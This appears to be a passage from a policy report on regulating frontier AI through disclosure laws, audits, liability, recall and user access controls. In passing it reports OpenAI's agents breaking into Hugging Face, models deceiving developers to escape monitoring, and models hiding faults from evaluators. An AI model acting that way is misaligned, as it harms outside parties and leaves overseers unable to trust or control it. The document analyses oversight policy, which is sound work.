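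Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on the catch-up time. Suppose releasing a model without review would add a 12 percent chance per year of a $10 billion disaster, and a perfect review would remove this risk. If an equally dangerous open model appears after a year, the review prevents about 12 percentage points of risk. If it appears after six months, the review prevents about 6 points, which is exactly enough to justify a 30-day wait at the earlier figures. If it appears after three months, the review prevents only 3 points, and the wait costs more than it saves.

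A short gap therefore weakens the case for withholding a model from the public, but it strengthens the case for early access, because defenders have less time to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities. If defenders had to wait 30 days for a permit, they would lose about a sixth of a six-month head start.

Domestic rules can still help even when foreign models are available. The strongest model attackers can get matters most, and as long as American companies have the strongest models, American law can affect when attackers get them and with what safeguards. Running a very large open model also takes expensive hardware and some skill, which stops many casual attackers, though not a hostile state. International agreement would help more. Carpenter and Ezell's example of European drug regulation suggests that countries can converge on stricter standards, but that took decades.

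Internal use is a different kind of gap because Congress could close it. A developer that trains and runs a model in the United States is within reach of American inspectors, whether or not it has customers. The SAFE AI draft would cover internal use, but violations would be hard to detect. Carpenter and Ezell suggest tracking large amounts of computing power, which could reveal that a developer had trained a new model but not what the company then let the model do.

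## What can be achieved without prior approval?

A government can regulate frontier models without requiring approval before release. It can require developers to publish what they know, send in auditors, make developers pay for the damage they cause, order a model's withdrawal, or restrict who may use it. Three US states have passed laws of the first two kinds. These measures rarely delay a release, so they avoid the objection that delay does too much harm. Most take effect only after a model is in use, so they help least when the harm is sudden or permanent.

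### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the country's first frontier AI safety law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that the governor had vetoed, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later retraining. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an archive of AI policy documents, these large developers must:

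- Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and explain any material change to it within 30 days.
- Publish a report by the time they deploy a new model, summarizing their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

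SB 53 turns a voluntary company policy into a legal obligation by requiring the developer to follow its own framework. But the developer writes the policy and can change it. SB 53 would not have forced Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's own policy didn't require that.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of its text with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce parts of the act and can write further rules. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*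 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
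| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

For a company at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably matter more to most developers.

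Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that future regulation will need. That is a sensible reason to start with disclosure, but the results so far are mixed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that xAI complies with the law using a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, and New York's isn't due until January 2028.

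Those summaries may be short, because the legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In California and New York, unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably wouldn't have qualified on any of these grounds.

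A broader definition, one that doesn't require actual harm, would catch more warnings. The discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act used such a definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). But a definition that is too broad could bring in thousands of trivial reports, and the office receiving them may miss an important one. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, praises the FDA's database of adverse incidents as a possible model for AI but warns that vague rules could lead to over-reporting.

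Disclosure can't stop a developer that honestly reports a serious risk and releases the model anyway. Since the report may come out on the day of launch, critics may have no time to respond before the public gets access.

### Independent audits

Illinois will require annual independent audits to address a different weakness, that outsiders can't tell whether a developer's published account is true. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals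 next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new element as independent verification.

The audit checks whether a company kept its commitments. If the company promises to run ten tests before each launch, the auditor can find out whether it ran them. But a company that promises very little can pass easily, because the audit holds it only to what it promised.

#### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects this to start a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The law requires auditors to show competence and audits to meet generally accepted standards, which hardly exist for frontier AI. It doesn't expressly let a state agency fill in the details of either requirement. Illinois also has no system for licensing auditors, whereas the FRONTIER Act includes one.

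There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. A regulator could copy all three changes for AI. Repeat measurements would work well for automated tests but badly for judgments about rare disasters, because the probability of a disaster is much harder to measure than emissions.

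California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models a defense against some lawsuits. That would reward developers for seeking certification but weaken victims' claims if the certifier had been careless. Another California bill, AB 1405, would instead require AI auditors to enroll with the state and would give people a way to report misconduct. A public register would help companies that buy audits avoid dishonest auditors, though these companies don't always want strict auditing.

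#### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit is also slow. OpenAI's autumn releases were 75 days apart, and at that pace nearly five flagship models could appear between audits.

Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could keep up with model development. They would also have the deep access that METR considers necessary for catching a model that hides its faults. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

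However, the promises let a company choose the evaluators, limit what they publish and end the arrangement. OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so embedded evaluators would need a right to publish or at least to inform a regulator. Even with that right, evaluators who cannot block a release can only warn people about it. The White House accord that six companies signed the same month has the same limit.

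### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful even when no official prescribes precautions. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. Courts can handle such a claim because the alleged victim is identifiable, the conversations were recorded, and the company can afford to pay damages. Suits over a cyberattack would be harder, since the attacker may have used several models and other tools. The RAISE Act expressly lets developers argue that someone else was responsible. It gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights unchanged.

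#### A firm that cannot pay

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a disaster costs $L$, has probability $p$, and the company owns assets worth $W$, then

$$\text{expected payment} = p \times \min(L, W)$$

Suppose that a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million. It would save the company $5 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. The company would need at least $100 billion in assets before the safeguard paid for itself. (All these figures are invented.)

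Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. With $100 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $100 million a year, and the safeguard would cut it by $50 million, just enough to cover the safeguard's cost. This assumes that insurers can tell a good safeguard from a bad one, but they have no past claims to go by. A $1 trillion loss could bankrupt the insurers too, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

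#### Testing combined with liability

In an earlier working paper with the same title, the same three economists compared liability with testing and approval (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023). Their model assumes a single developer that chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty brings more benefit and more uncertainty about harm. In the first period, the developer either tests the algorithm on a small group or releases it to everyone. In the second, it decides whether to sell the algorithm or withdraw it.

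Let $u$ stand for the benefit to users, which the developer collects in full through the price, and $\phi^2$ for the harm to each household. With $N$ households plus the developer, society gains from a release only if

$$\phi^2 \le \frac{u}{N+1}$$

Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm to itself and sells whenever $\phi^2 \le u$. It will therefore sell many algorithms that do more harm than good.

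Guerreiro and colleagues reach four conclusions about regulation:

- **Approval after testing** falls short. The regulator blocks the worst algorithms, but the developer still makes its algorithm too risky because it ignores most of the harm that remains after approval.
- **Full liability** gives the best outcome, since the developer now bears every cost.
- **Liability capped at the developer's revenue** falls short. The cap removes the worst outcomes from the developer's calculation, so releasing without a test looks safer than it is.
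- **Mandatory testing with capped liability** gives the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, and comes close to it in general if testing is cheap. The developer doesn't need approval.

The last result may seem surprising, because the developer still can't pay for a disaster. It depends on what the developer knows after the test. Leaving out a common factor for the number of users, its profit from selling is

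$$u - \phi^2 - \min(N\phi^2, u)$$

If the harm is large enough to reach the cap, the developer hands over all its revenue, $u$, and is left with a loss of $\phi^2$ from its own share of the harm, so it withdraws the algorithm. Losing its revenue is enough to deter a developer that knows a disaster is coming, even if it couldn't pay for all the harm.

This works only if the test reveals the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that testing on a tiny group reveals it completely, that the developer can reverse a release, and that the regulator can measure the damage and charge for it. The first assumption is the least realistic for frontier models, since vetted users' behavior reveals little about what attackers would do, and nobody can ethically test for an epidemic. If a small probability of catastrophe remains after testing, the developer still weighs the catastrophe at the capped value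 and may take the risk.

#### The later version favors approval

The result about testing and liability still circulates, for example in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, but Guerreiro and colleagues have since changed their model and their main conclusion. In the May 2026 version, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, they assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm and that regulators can't observe what developers really believe. In this model, tests may also yield no information, and even a successful test leaves some doubt.

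Liability now fails even without a cap, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A tax on expected harm could correct for this if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The best policy in this version has two stages. The regulator limits the number of early users when uncertainty is high, then approves or forbids wide release based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Drug law has a similar structure, with one authorization for clinical trials and another for marketing.

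The newer result doesn't simply correct the older one, because the two models make different assumptions. In the 2026 model, the developer has already designed its algorithm, so it can't respond to an approval rule by making the algorithm riskier. That response was why approval fell short in the first version. A real developer may be optimistic and also choose how much risk to take, in which case a law would plausibly need both approval and liability. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge outcomes by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the regulator is wrong, or politicians control it, the case for approval is weaker than the model suggests.

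Compensation is paid after the injury, so it can pay for repairs to a hospital's computers but can't bring back patients who died while the computers were down.

### Monitoring and recall

If something goes wrong with a hosted model, the developer can withdraw it or take a smaller step, such as tightening a classifier for every customer at once, removing a tool or restoring the previous version. The smaller steps matter because withdrawing a model is so disruptive that a developer may hesitate to do it on weak evidence.

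The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that a recall can take effect within hours. It is weak evidence of how much harm a recall prevents, because the jailbreak that prompted it seems to have been minor. Bullock points out that officials had to use legal powers not designed for AI. A recall law could specify which official decides, what evidence is required and how to appeal.

Recalling a model does not remove what users have already taken from it. They keep the exploits it wrote, the instructions it gave and any smaller model they trained on its answers. If misuse causes 20 break-ins a day and the developer takes three days to notice, 60 break-ins will happen before the developer can shut the model down. Biological misuse could stay hidden for much longer, since months may pass between a conversation and an outbreak.

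None of this works for open or stolen weights. A website can delete the weights it hosts, but anyone with a copy can post them again. The remaining defenses are outside the model. Software companies can patch flaws, and firms that make custom DNA can screen orders.

### Controlling users instead of models

The last alternative is to restrict who can use the model's most dangerous abilities, without changing the model itself. The developer checks a customer's identity and purpose, then assigns a tier of access. OpenAI's Daybreak program and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program both work this way. Anthropic's test of its tiers showed that the safeguards work very differently for each tier, but it did not show how often the company approves the wrong people.

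Screening a large population for a rare kind of person produces many mistakes. Suppose a million people apply for access and 1 in 500 is an attacker. A check that correctly classifies 95 percent of attackers and 95 percent of honest applicants would stop 1,900 attackers and let 100 through. It would also turn away 49,900 honest people, about 26 for every attacker it stops. Tightening the check would stop more attackers but turn away more honest people, and relaxing it would do the opposite.

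These mistakes would hurt some honest applicants more than others. A bank can assign staff to a long application, while a three-person security firm or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may give up. Independent researchers who look for flaws in models can seem suspicious in an application, because they often have no employer to vouch for them and want to do what attackers do. If developers admit only researchers they trust, they may exclude their toughest critics.

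Rules based on nationality are even cruder. The June directive targeted foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, including Legion LegalTech, the firm that sued over it. A hostile state can try to get around such rules by stealing an approved user's login or recruiting an employee.

Identity checks are also designed to stop dangerous people, so they wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

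### Which measures cover each other's gaps

Some of these measures work much better in pairs, because one supplies information or a motive that the other lacks.

| Combination | How one measure helps the other | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Published promises give the auditor something to check, and the audit shows whether they are true | Weak promises, unless the law sets a minimum |
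| Incident reports and recall | A report from one company can prompt others to look for the same fault and withdraw a model early | Harm before anyone notices |
| Audits and insurance | An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to hire strict auditors | Losses too large for the insurer |
| Testing and liability | Tests show the developer which harms it would pay for | Harms that tests can't reveal |
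| Identity checks and monitoring | Banned attackers can't easily return under a new name | Stolen accounts and the model's own conduct |

Combining audits with insurance is especially promising because it changes who pays the auditor. The insurer would choose the auditor, and a false clean report could cost the insurer billions. The insurer could also demand tests that no legislature had thought of. But it would care about losses only up to the policy's limit, so the law would have to set that limit high.

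For a hosted model with moderate risks, a law that used all five pairs could achieve most of what an approval law would. Developers would publish their tests, auditors would verify them, and monitoring would catch many attackers before they did much damage. The state laws do only part of this. They would need a wider definition of incidents, minimum standards for company frameworks, and auditors who don't depend on the developer for their fees.

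#### Harms that need a decision before release

Suppose instead that a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and believes the danger is exaggerated. Under the California and New York laws, it could post its risk assessment on the same day as the weights. An annual audit might take place months later. Liability wouldn't deter a developer that expects no harm, and its assets couldn't cover the damage from an epidemic. Nobody could recall the copies, and people could use them without an account. Only a decision not to publish the weights would keep the model from people who would misuse it.

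A hosted model can pose the same problem if one successful use is enough for a catastrophe, such as a single hacking session that could disable a power grid. Monitoring would have to catch the first attacker on the first day, before he got what he needed. For these harms, someone has to judge the safeguards before launch.

The person who decides to stop a model could work for the developer. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to, and disclosure, audits and liability make such decisions more likely. But none of these can stop a developer that is confident and wrong from releasing a model. A court order could, but only if a judge had the evidence before the release.
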